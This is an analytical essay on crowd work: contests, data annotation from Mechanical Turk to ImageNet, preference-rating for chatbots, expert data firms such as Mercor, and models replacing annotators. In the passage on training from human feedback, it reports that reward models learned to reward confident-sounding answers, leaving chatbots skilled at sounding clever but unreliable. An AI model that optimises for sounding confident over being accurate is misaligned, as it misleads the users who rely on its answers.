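Most contest entrants earn nothing. In the immune-gene contest, participants spent 2,684 hours on their programs, so the $6,000 prize pool came to $2.24 an hour, about as much as a typical worker earned on Mechanical Turk. InnoCentive's solvers did better on average. About 4.6% of entries won, so if each winner received $20,000, the average entry earned about $900 for roughly 40 hours of work. But solvers couldn't rely on that income, because the other 95% of entries earned nothing.

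Lakhani accepted part of this objection in an interview with Xconomy (2009), saying that most competitors "over-invest" and spend more than they can win back. But he said people also compete for status, to learn and for fun. Evidence from Topcoder supports this. Only about a third of its algorithm contests had cash prizes, and executives saw little difference in performance between contests with and without them. A high rating could also help a programmer get a job, since companies such as Google and Facebook encouraged some applicants to obtain one.

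Fun and status explain why people enter contests they may not win, and entrants who know the odds are in a better position than a worker who finishes a task and is refused payment. But a dull problem from an unknown sponsor offers neither fun nor status, so a firm with 10,000 forms to copy would probably have to pay for every one.

Another objection is that sponsors must state the problem precisely. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard a clear statement and a test for solutions as essential, and they suggest that a failed contest can warn a firm that it has described its problem badly. That warning may be useful, but the 117 unsolved InnoCentive problems could also have been too hard, and a firm can't tell from the failure alone whether the difficulty or the description was to blame.

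Someone also has to reduce a large problem to one small enough for a contest. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* describes contests to speed up PLINK, a program researchers use to look for links between genes and disease. Before they could open the contest, the organisers had to interview researchers, measure which parts of PLINK were slow, extract the code for one statistical calculation, and build test data and a scoring method. They also had to understand how the component that entrants would replace fitted into the rest of PLINK.

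The best reply is that the organisers needed to know only what the component should do, not how to improve it. Broadcast search can therefore complement decomposition, because once somebody has identified a hard piece, outsiders can be asked to solve it. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that outsiders might also help define the problem. That help would be harder to reward, because there is usually no test for the best definition.

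### Contests in 2025 and 2026

The contest platforms have lasted longer than Mechanical Turk, though mostly under new owners. The British company Wazoku bought InnoCentive in 2020, and Google has owned Kaggle, the best-known site for data-science contests, since 2017. Scientific contests also continue. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* counts more than 60 biomedical challenges from the DREAM project and its partner Sage Bionetworks. It also describes the KDD Cup, a data-mining contest held annually since 1997, with data from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and prizes usually between $30,000 and $50,000.

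AI systems now compete with people in contests that software can score. In July 2025, an OpenAI system came second in a ten-hour final on the Japanese site AtCoder. Entrants had to find the best solution they could to a problem with no known perfect answer. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best student team solved 11. In December, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a regular AtCoder contest against about 800 people.

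Having a model make a thousand attempts removes the objection about unpaid work, since no person produces the 999 that lose. But attempts by one model tend to resemble one another. If the qualities of any two attempts have a correlation of *ρ*, the best attempt's expected lead over the average is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.75 halves that lead, so the best of 100 attempts is expected to be only about as good as the best of six independent ones. Adding human entrants would restore some of the variety.

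A sponsor with an automatic scoring program may no longer need outside entrants. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models write many versions of a program, scores them automatically and uses the best as starting points for more. The immune-gene problem would suit such a system well, because Lakhani and colleagues had already removed the biology and built the scorer. For sponsors who judge entries by hand, AI-written entries that are easy to produce add to the reading without making the best one easier to recognise.

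## Annotation, the lasting success

Netflix could score the entries in its contest because its customers had already rated the films. Most machine learning problems have no such record, so somebody has to produce the answers. *Annotation* is the work of attaching labels or judgments to data, mainly to train or test machine learning systems. It grew more and lasted longer than any other use of crowd work.

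When a picture library asks whether a photograph shows a dog, it wants to know about that photograph. A company training a program to recognise dogs may buy the same label, but only as an example for the program to learn from. The company may never look at the photograph again, and it can tolerate many more mistakes.

### Four workers or one expert

Language researchers had long paid trained annotators, which was slow and expensive. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether workers on Mechanical Turk could do the job. They chose five tasks that already had expert labels and bought ten new labels for every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

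| Task | Labels | Cost | Ten workers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | Correlation with experts 0.69 (a single expert: 0.60) |
| Rate how similar two words are, such as "boy" and "lad" | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation with an earlier study 0.95 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 90% correct (experts agree on 91% to 96%) |
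| Decide which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct |
| Choose the meaning of "president" in a sentence | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct |

In the last task, the workers' majority label differed from the experts' on only one of 177 sentences. In that sentence, the experts had mistakenly labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

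Snow and colleagues are best known for finding that four non-experts can match one expert. That figure is an average for only one task, rating emotions in headlines. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine, and even ten workers could not match an expert on fear. The comparison also favours the workers because it sets the average of several workers' ratings against one expert's ratings. Averaging reduces the noise in anyone's ratings, so four experts would probably have beaten four workers.

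At these prices, few requesters would have cared. Workers received about a tenth of a cent for deciding whether one sentence followed from another. If each decision took ten seconds, they earned 36 cents an hour, roughly a fifth of the median wage that Hara and colleagues later measured on the platform.

Some workers were much more accurate than others, so Snow and colleagues also tried weighting their votes. They first compared each worker's answers with the experts' on a sample of items. In a simple version of their rule, a worker who is right with probability *p* gets the weight:

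log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One worker at 90% therefore outvotes five at 60%, and a worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of about four percentage points on the sentence task and three on the event-ordering task.

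Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth made a similar case for images in the same year. Their workers typed keywords, picked out relevant pictures, clicked on landmarks and traced outlines, usually for one or two cents a task. In slides reproduced by Hays in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, Sorokin put the price of annotating 100,000 images at $5,000. Workers generally placed a landmark within five to ten pixels of one another on a 500-by-500 screen, though some of the work was plainly bad. Sorokin advised against relying on voting alone and considered mixing in questions with known answers the most important safeguard. He also warned that higher pay "can actually attract scammers".

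Other researchers soon followed. *Creating Speech and Language Data with Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2010) describes a workshop that year for which Callison-Burch and Dredze gave researchers $100 of credit each to spend on any annotation task they liked. The workshop produced 35 papers.

### Building ImageNet

The image collection ImageNet showed how far this approach could scale. Its builders started from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into about 80,000 concepts and arranges them from general to specific, such as "mammal" to "dog" to "husky". They aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures of most of these concepts (Deng, Dong and colleagues, *ImageNet*, 2009).

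Software first collected candidate pictures from several search engines. Only about one result in ten matched its category, so the software gathered more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Because each search engine returned at most about a thousand images, the software also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

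Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw a set of candidate images, with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and said whether each image contained the object. Deng and colleagues noticed that people agreed readily about cats but not about Burmese cats, so a fixed number of votes would have been too many for one category and too few for the other. For each category, they had at least ten people vote on a sample of images and used the results to estimate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be.

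| Votes so far | Probability that the image shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |

For each remaining image, the software kept asking workers until the probability that the label was correct passed a set threshold. With a threshold of 95%, two "yes" votes would be enough for a cat, but even three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. The probabilities come from the crowd's consensus, so they don't account for mistakes that most people share.

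By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. A separate group of people checked 80 of the categories and found that 99.7% of the images belonged there, a measure called *precision*. Precision does not count good images that workers rejected by mistake, but these hardly mattered because the web could supply more. Between 2008 and 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries went through more than 160 million candidate images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

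ImageNet also avoided the very general labels of the ESP Game, because every question named a category. Its categories include 147 kinds of dog, and they separate river banks from financial banks.

Marking where an object is takes longer than saying whether it is there. Asking five people to draw a box around the same dog and comparing the results would have been expensive, so the builders of ImageNet used a three-step workflow instead. One worker drew a box around one object, a second checked that the box fitted tightly, and a third checked whether every object of that kind had a box. This was cheaper because checking a box is much quicker than drawing one. The software tested both checkers on images with known answers. In a sample of 2,000 images, 97.9% had boxes around all the relevant objects, and 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

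From 2010, researchers competed every year to write the program that best recognised 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, trained on about 1.2 million labelled pictures. A neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, so much of AI research turned to neural networks. COCO (2014) had more detailed labels, with outlines of 2.5 million objects in more than 328,000 images. For SQuAD (2016), a test of reading comprehension, workers wrote over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text.

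### Why the work suited crowds

Annotation avoids most of the difficulties that crowds had with other work. The items are independent, so a worker can judge one picture without seeing the others. Each item needs little context, usually a definition and a few examples. The requester can also check workers by mixing in items with known answers.

Training a program also makes scattered errors less harmful. Suppose 20% of the answers to the dog question are wrong at random. Among photographs of any particular kind, right answers still outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so the pattern is there for the program to find, only fainter. As a rough rule, if a fraction *e* of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the program needs this many times as many examples to learn equally well:

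1 / (1 − 2*e*)²

For *e* = 0.2, that is about 2.8 times as many. The company could instead buy three votes on each photograph, which would reduce the error rate to about 10%. It would then need only 1.6 times as many photographs as if workers made no mistakes, but 4.8 times as many labels. As long as unlabelled photographs are free, buying one vote on each of many photographs is cheaper. The picture library can't do this, because it wants the right answer for each of its own 10,000 photographs.

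Snow and colleagues found some direct evidence that noisy labels are good enough for training. They trained a simple program on 100 headlines and tested it on another 900. On five of the seven scales, it did better when trained on one worker's rating per headline than on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this is because the workers' ratings came from several people, whose biases partly cancelled out, while an expert's bias affected the whole set. The program was very weak in both cases, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12, so the result is little guide to how large the advantage would be for a better program.

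### Errors that don't cancel out

A program also learns the mistakes that workers share, such as labeling wolves as huskies. Such a mistake can go unnoticed in the *test set*, the examples researchers keep back to measure a program's accuracy, where repeating it counts as a correct answer.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Software picked out labels that seemed doubtful, and five workers on Mechanical Turk reviewed each one. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and the errors were mainly systematic. The true rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels the software passed. But the average doesn't measure paid annotators'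 accuracy, since some of the datasets got their labels in other ways. Amazon Reviews, for instance, uses customers' star ratings.

Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 errors among the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. That error rate of about 6% is hard to reconcile with a precision of 99.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five errors, again 0.3%. Part of the difference comes from what counts as an error. The 2,916 include 597 images that showed both the labelled object and the suggested alternative, and 598 on which the workers reached no majority. The workers agreed that the alternative was right in 1,428 cases, or 2.9% of the set.

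That is still about ten times the earlier estimate, and the form of the question may explain much of the gap. The workers who built ImageNet decided only whether a picture matched one category, while the later workers saw example pictures of both the given label and its most likely alternative. Someone who has never seen a cheetah and a leopard side by side can easily mistake one for the other.

On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, larger networks reproduced the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did and gave the corrected labels less often, evidently because they had learned the pattern in the mistakes. At ImageNet's actual error rate, correcting the labels did not change how the networks ranked. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled examples had been 6% more prevalent, the small network ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50. A company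 with messier data than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong network and see no sign of a problem in its test results.

Other labels have no correct value. In the headline task, a single expert's anger ratings had a correlation of only 0.46 with the average of the other experts' ratings. Nine workers could match an expert on surprise largely because the experts agreed so little. Averaging makes such ratings more stable, but it also hides real differences between readers. If half the readers find a headline joyful and half find it sad, the average suggests mild feelings that none of them had.

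Asking workers to write examples causes a different problem, because people who must write hundreds of sentences find quick ways to do it. For SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, workers saw a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a program could sort these sentences correctly about 67% of the time without the caption, compared with about a third by guessing. Many workers had made a false sentence by adding a word such as "nobody", and a true one by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog". A requester who checked the sentences one at a time would have approved them all, because each was a good answer on its own and the shortcuts only show up across thousands of examples.

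### Teaching chatbots what people prefer

Language models created demand for judgments of a vaguer kind, about which answers are helpful. In training from human feedback, a worker reads two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. A second program, called a *reward model*, learns to give every answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

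If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that a worker will prefer A 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, so tens of thousands of human choices can guide its training on millions of answers that nobody reads.

Each comparison is still a small, independent task, and the reward model can be trained despite some disagreement among workers. The roughly 40 contractors who compared answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Biases that workers share are a more serious problem. If most workers prefer answers that sound confident and don't check the facts, the reward model learns to reward confidence.

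This seems to have happened to some extent. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) attributes ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote what a helpful assistant would say and rated its answers. According to the feature, chatbots trained on such ratings became very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was an exception, because software can run code to test whether it works.

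AI companies tried to create comparable tests for other professions by paying experts to write them. In one project that the feature describes, several hundred people wrote requests that a user might make, then an ideal answer to each, and finally a detailed list of criteria that a good answer must meet. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A program can then check new answers against the list one criterion at a time. The expert divides a difficult judgment into small pieces and software does them, which is the opposite of how Mechanical Turk divided the work.

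### From microtasks to hired experts

The company behind that project was Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment service. It used AI to interview foreign engineers and matched them with technology firms, but changed its business after many AI developers asked it for experts. By its own account, about 30,000 professionals now work through it each week.

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information, as relayed by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor also wants to expand beyond its few large customers. Foody describes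 selling evaluation and training to ordinary businesses, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it is seeking Chinese AI developers as clients.

Its older rivals are also large. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Surge AI reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024.

Hourly pay is far higher than it was on Mechanical Turk. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys, while a copywriting job at Mercor started at $45. Most people evidently can't work full time at such rates. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, or about $410 million for the half-year. Split among 30,000 people, that is about $525 a week each, or less than 12 hours' work at $45 an hour. This estimate is rough, because the payout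 and the number of workers come from different sources and the number of workers surely varied. The third that Mercor keeps equals about 50% of workers' pay, compared with the 10% Amazon charged in 2006.

The work is no more secure than before. A 凤凰网 feature follows Katya, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and lost that work to ChatGPT. To join Mercor, Katya had to pass an interview with an AI, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Managers referred only to "the client", so Katya never learned whose model the answers were for. The project stopped after two days, and a manager cancelled it a few days later, when Katya was already counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction meeting 45 minutes after signing. Like most workers in the feature, Katya used a pseudonym for fear of retaliation.

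Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working extra hours on top of full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them, like the workers who valued Mechanical Turk, have few good alternatives. Workers have also sued Scale AI and Surge AI, arguing that the companies should have treated them as employees rather than independent contractors.

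Clients face risks too, because a company that trains models for several competing laboratories holds information about what each is trying to teach its model. The anonymous workers who labelled pictures of dogs had no such information. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a security breach.

### Models as annotators

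Language models can now do much of the labelling that once went to crowds. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than workers on Mechanical Turk, for less than a third of a cent per label. Many of the workers had become careless, which may explain part of that lead. But *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) lists several other studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers, and the models have improved greatly since.

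Ferrazzo also tried replacing the participants in two linguistic studies with a model. In one study, 34 people who had spoken Spanish and English since childhood read Spanish sentences with an English noun, such as "Ya estamos en __ plane", and chose between the masculine article "el" and the feminine "la". The researcher wanted to know how often they followed the gender of the equivalent Spanish noun. For inanimate nouns with a feminine equivalent, the participants chose "la" 62% of the time, while OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini chose it 80% of the time. The model went through the items once in 72 seconds, while a person took about 25 minutes.

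Ferrazzo concludes that the model outperformed the participants, but the study was meant to find out how bilingual people actually talk, not to test their Spanish. The right answer was therefore 62%, and the model was wrong by 18 percentage points. A stronger model might imitate bilingual speakers more closely, but nobody could tell without asking the speakers. Models can replace annotators when somebody can check the answer, but they are a poor replacement when the research is about the people themselves.

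Workers who secretly use language models create the same difficulty for researchers who think they are studying people. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. Among those with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, the share was 60%.

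These percentages measure how many researchers had noticed the problem, not how many answers came from models. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that people who worried about the problem were more likely to take part. That would make the percentages too high, but some researchers had probably received model-written answers without realising, which would make them too low. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, one of Mechanical Turk's main competitors, admitted using a model for open-ended questions.

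Of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers, 41 had expected them and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precaution was a warning, followed by questions that test whether the worker is paying attention. About a third of the 31 disabled copying and pasting, and six added CAPTCHAs. Most researchers identified a model's work by the style of the writing or by suspiciously fast answers, and only five used detection software, which is unreliable. A little over half excluded the suspect answers, while 17 of the 44 rejected workers' submissions and 17 blocked workers. Since the evidence was often only the style of the writing, some of those workers may have lost their pay because they wrote fluently.

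Some researchers who need people's own words now prefer a small group of annotators whom they know and can check regularly. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest short, interesting tasks with fair pay, or supervised sessions when authenticity is essential. They see less reason to forbid models when the question is factual. Of the 120 people who gave an opinion, half accepted some use, such as correcting grammar or drafting an answer that a person then verifies, and 14 said it was never acceptable.

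Velutharambath and colleagues also used a model on their own data. Two of them read 127 free-text comments and identified 26 themes, and they gave the same task to Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The model found most of the same themes and two that the researchers had missed, but it split many themes into near-duplicates that the researchers had to merge by hand.

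## The 2013 agenda for complex crowd work

Annotation suited crowds because workers could label one picture without seeing the others. In most well-paid work, the parts depend on one another. People who write a book together need to know what is in one another's chapters, and a change to a car's engine may force changes to its body. In February 2013, *The Future of Crowd Work*, by Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, proposed a research agenda for getting crowds to do such work.

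Aniket Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the 2013 agenda with seven co-authors, six at universities and one at the freelance market oDesk. They asked whether they could foresee a form of crowd work that they would want their own children to do. Kittur began asking this after the birth of a daughter, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2013).

### Four premises

Their argument depends on four premises, which had very different levels of support at the time.

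| Premise | Support in 2013 |
|---|---|
| People can do parts of almost any job online | Partial: online markets already sold programming, design and translation, but "almost any job" was a guess |
| Valuable work usually has parts that depend on one another | Strong: researchers had studied such dependencies in organisations for decades |
| Organisations and distributed computers both have methods for managing these dependencies | Strong, but the methods relied on conditions that crowds lacked |
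| Platforms can apply these methods to crowds | Weak: a few prototypes, tested mostly on short pieces of writing |

Kittur and colleagues concluded that crowds of novices, experts and algorithms could do complex work on a large scale, in jobs that satisfied workers as well as requesters.

Kittur estimated that perhaps 20% of a job could go "down the wire". Even if that is right, separating the 20% from the rest takes time. A lawyer could send out document searches, for example, but would first have to explain the case and afterwards check the results. If explaining and checking took as long as the searches, the lawyer would save no time.

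The conclusion also depends on the assumption that complex work will create good jobs. Kittur and colleagues blamed low pay partly on a perception that workers were unskilled and interchangeable, so they expected more demanding work to bring better pay and new skills. But simple, badly paid steps can produce a complex product, as on an assembly line.

### Processors and employees

Kittur and colleagues compared a crowd market to a *distributed computer*, a group of separate machines that share one job by passing data over a network. Each worker is like a processor. In both cases, somebody has to divide the job into parts that can run at the same time, match each part to a suitable processor, and deliver the data it needs.

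"The Future of Crowd Work" draws on two kinds of dependency that managers also face. One arises when several jobs need the same limited resource, such as a pool of workers before a deadline. A distributed computing system handles this by scheduling tasks, and it reassigns a task if a machine fails. The other arises when one step produces what the next step needs. For example, somebody has to settle the outline of an article before others can write the sections.

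Kittur and colleagues pointed out that crowd workers differ from processors, which are usually reliable and don't need motivation. Employees do need motivation, but their managers can watch, promote and dismiss them. Requesters had much weaker tools. They could refuse to pay or damage a worker's rating, but a worker who left didn't lose a reference or a career. Workers also had little power over requesters, who promised nothing beyond the current task. Planning was a problem too, because nobody may be able to list all the subtasks in advance if the job changes as it goes along.

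Kittur and colleagues hoped that ideas from management and computing would make up for each other's weaknesses. But workers hired for five minutes may not suit either approach, because management works best with people who stay long enough to learn the job, and distributed computing works best with machines that do exactly what the program specifies.

### Soylent, CrowdForge and Turkomatic

The best evidence that workflows could overcome this came from three prototypes, two of them built by authors of the agenda.

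*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that brought crowd workers into Microsoft Word, using a workflow called *Find-Fix-Verify*. To shorten a paragraph, up to ten workers mark passages that could be cut. If at least a fifth of them mark the same passage, up to five others rewrite it, and up to five more vote against rewrites with bad grammar or a changed meaning. Finding and fixing are separate steps because a lazy worker who did both would choose the easiest problem. For example, one worker who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors inserted a single letter.

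Soylent shortened five texts to 78–90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 a paragraph. In a separate proofreading test, it caught 33 of 49 errors, while Word's checker caught 15.

Voting in the Verify step only modestly reduced errors. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of these but also 15 grammatical ones, leaving 92 suggestions, 18 of them ungrammatical. The error rate therefore fell only from 29% to 20%. Voting worked better in the proofreading test, where workers chose the best correction instead of rejecting bad ones. Nearly half of the proposed corrections were ungrammatical, but Soylent still fixed 29 of the 33 errors it caught.

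Splitting the text also created errors. One technical sentence described two parts of a number and gave the name of each in brackets. Two workers shortened it without seeing each other's changes. One deleted a name and kept the description, while the other did the reverse. Either cut would have been reasonable if both workers had made it.

Kittur and three colleagues built CrowdForge in 2011, modeling it on MapReduce, a method for dividing large computations among many machines. To produce an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, others each found a fact for one section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Software then put the paragraphs in order. Five articles made this way took an average of 36 tasks and cost $3.26 each. Other workers rated their quality at 4.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for eight articles that single workers wrote for $3.05 each.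 The Simple English Wikipedia article on New York scored 3.95. In an announcement by Carnegie Mellon University, Kittur foresaw using "hundreds of thousands or millions of workers" for creative work.

The result supports a much smaller claim, because the experiment compared a crowd with one poorly paid worker, not with a competent writer. Someone paid about $3 for a whole article has little reason to write a good one, and the single authors' articles averaged only 393 words, compared with 658 for the groups'. A city guide is also easy to divide, because the history section hardly affects the transport section. But every section depends on the outline, and in one case a bad outline damaged the whole article.

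CrowdForge's builders also tried a harder task, turning a scientific paper on popularity in a music market into a news story. With help from two journalists, they designed 31 subtasks and had to revise some several times. The story took 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100. A journalist was impressed by many of the opening sentences, but none of them mentioned the important finding that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The scientific paper's author said many professional reporters had missed it too.

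Turkomatic tried to have crowd workers plan the work as well as do it. A worker who received a request either carried it out or divided it into smaller requests for others, until every piece was small enough to do directly. Workers then combined the results. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann, who built the system, tested it in 2012 and found that crowds planning without supervision succeeded only some of the time. Quality improved substantially when the requester stepped in to correct the plan, so having one person who understood the whole job still helped.

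Kittur and colleagues acknowledged that crowd workflows were "still quite brittle" and worked best on narrowly defined tasks. They presented this as a problem for research to solve.

### What 100 workers said

The agenda covers twelve research areas. Kittur and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk $2 each to comment on these areas and suggest designs. They received 104 responses, half from the United States and half from India, and removed four that were incomplete or inconsistent. All the respondents had completed more than 500 approved tasks. Americans averaged about 9,000 and Indians about 6,600.

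Kittur and colleagues call the survey informal and relatively small. They quote individual comments but mostly don't say how many respondents shared each view, so the survey is better evidence of what workers objected to than of how common each objection was. It also left out people who had tried the platform and quickly given up.

### Organising the work

Six of the research areas concern the work process. For *workflow*, Kittur and colleagues proposed testing many combinations of instructions, payments and ways of dividing a task, and reusing the designs that worked. Researchers would then move on to essays, music and civic planning. The agenda doesn't explain how methods for shortening a paragraph could be extended to planning a city, where people disagree about what a good result would be.

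*Quality control* had received the most attention, but the known methods worked best for questions with a fixed set of answers. Five people asked to write an essay will produce five different essays, so there is no majority answer to choose. One idea was to predict the quality of the work from how a person did it, such as their clicks and scrolling, but Kittur and colleagues warned that this could threaten privacy. A worker also pointed out a weakness in the usual methods: "People collude to agree on wrong answers to trick the system."

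The main question in *task assignment* was whether workers should pick tasks from a list or platforms should send them suitable ones. Several workers complained about the effort of finding work.

Kittur and colleagues hoped that *hierarchy* would give crowds some of the advantages of a firm, where managers divide the work, settle disputes and make sure the results fit together. They imagined people managing one job and working under someone else on the next. Nobody had yet compared the existing ways of putting crowd workers in charge of others, and they suggested studying whether workers were willing to manage one another. One worker called the absence of hierarchy one of the most satisfying aspects of Mechanical Turk: "Anyone can be their own boss." This comment raises a larger difficulty for the agenda, because the structure that makes complex work possible may remove something that workers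 like about crowd work.

In *real-time work*, retainers had already cut recruitment time to a few seconds. The next problems were to speed up the work itself and to serve many requesters at once. Kittur and colleagues imagined taking a napkin sketch to a designer, a usability analyst and a programmer in a single afternoon. They were vaguer about *synchronous collaboration*, in which strangers would have to form a team within about an hour, and left the question of which tasks would suit such teams to later research.

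### Software and crowds

In the area called *crowds guiding AIs*, workers' answers train software and fill in for it where it fails. Kittur and colleagues suggested that algorithms should model the biases in people's answers instead of treating every label as true. This area interested workers least, and the researchers thought the workers might have good reason, since they could be training machines to replace themselves.

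*AIs guiding crowds* reverses the roles. Software would decide which pieces of work could still be improved, assign them to the people most likely to improve them, and teach workers the skills they lacked. Kittur and colleagues added that workers must be able to report problems, stop the process and modify the software. A worker who noticed CrowdForge's bad outline, for example, could then have sent it back instead of writing a paragraph for it. Whether management by algorithm would be better than ordinary management was still an open question.

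For *platforms*, they challenged researchers to build new markets and cited Google as proof that two graduate students can change an industry. One famous success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Their more useful point was that a platform's design affects the balance of power between requesters and workers, and that regulation might limit what platforms could do.

### Better jobs

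The remaining areas concern the workers. For *job design*, Kittur and colleagues drew on research in ordinary firms, which found that people do better with varied tasks, some freedom, and feedback. They proposed that each worker complete "a whole and identifiable piece of work" and know why it matters.

That conflicts with dividing a job into pieces small enough for strangers to do. A CrowdForge worker who supplied one fact about New York completed a task, but hardly a whole piece of work. Kittur and colleagues recognised that context helps workers decide whether they want to contribute, but that it takes time to absorb and may reveal a requester's secrets. They called for a balance but didn't specify one.

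*Reputation* involved another trade-off, between hiring speed and information about workers. Mechanical Turk let requesters hire people almost instantly because it showed them little beyond an approval rate. oDesk provided more information, but hiring there involved negotiation. Kittur and colleagues wanted a system that kept hiring fast, provided better records, let workers use pseudonyms, and prevented cheats from inventing identities to praise themselves.

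The proposal for *motivation* was vague. Requesters and platforms were to consider enjoyment, recognition and a sense of purpose as well as money. One worker suggested, more concretely, rewarding requesters who gave clear instructions, paid quickly and paid more.

### Career ladders, communication and learning

Kittur and colleagues combined the research areas into three design goals. The first was to create career ladders, because crowd work was "largely a dead-end job". A newcomer might become a trusted worker, then an hourly contractor and finally an employee. Trusted workers would test new tasks, prepare questions with known answers and train beginners. MobileWorks, a crowd-work company, already promoted some workers to management.

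The last step moves the worker from crowd work into an ordinary job. Kurt Luther, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, asked students on a course page, also called *The Future of Crowd Work*, whether such proposals would end up recreating today's traditional jobs. The proposals also raise the question of who would pay for the training, since a requester may train a worker for a month who then spends the next month on another requester's tasks.

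The second goal was better communication. Kittur and colleagues called it a "popular myth" that bad work came mainly from lazy, stupid or deceitful workers. In their experience, the cause was often unclear instructions or a faulty form, and the workers agreed. The researchers proposed templates for common tasks, trial runs by trusted workers, and a way for workers to ask questions while working.

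Requesters had a financial reason to resist this. In *Turkopticon*, published two months later, Irani and Silberman quote a large requester who said that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. If a requester's time is worth $30 an hour, spending more than six seconds on an email costs more than a five-cent task. But one message about a confusing instruction could improve thousands of answers, so some communication should pay for itself. The head of a crowdsourcing company told Irani that many complaints could prompt the company to revise its software, but that it rarely reversed earlier decisions. Workers' messages could therefore improve later tasks without helping the people who sent them.

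The third goal was learning. Tasks would teach skills while producing something useful, as in the early version of Duolingo, and workers would earn credentials for those skills. Kittur and colleagues also suggested using data from this work to automate some of the simpler tasks. Beginners would start with those tasks, so automating them could remove the bottom of the career ladder.

### Piecework and the limits of design

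Kittur and colleagues worried about low pay and about payment per task, which they compared to factory piecework and which encourages people to game the system. They also feared a new form of *Taylorism*, named after the engineer Frederick Taylor, who divided factory work into simple, standardised steps. Crowd work could likewise make thinking more efficient while teaching workers nothing. Factories adopted better job designs after decades of struggle by workers, but crowd workers would be easier to exploit because they spent so little time with each requester.

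Some of the evidence for Kittur and colleagues' optimism also supported these fears. They acknowledged that if novices can write, translate or design products with the right workflow, requesters can replace skilled workers with cheaper ones.
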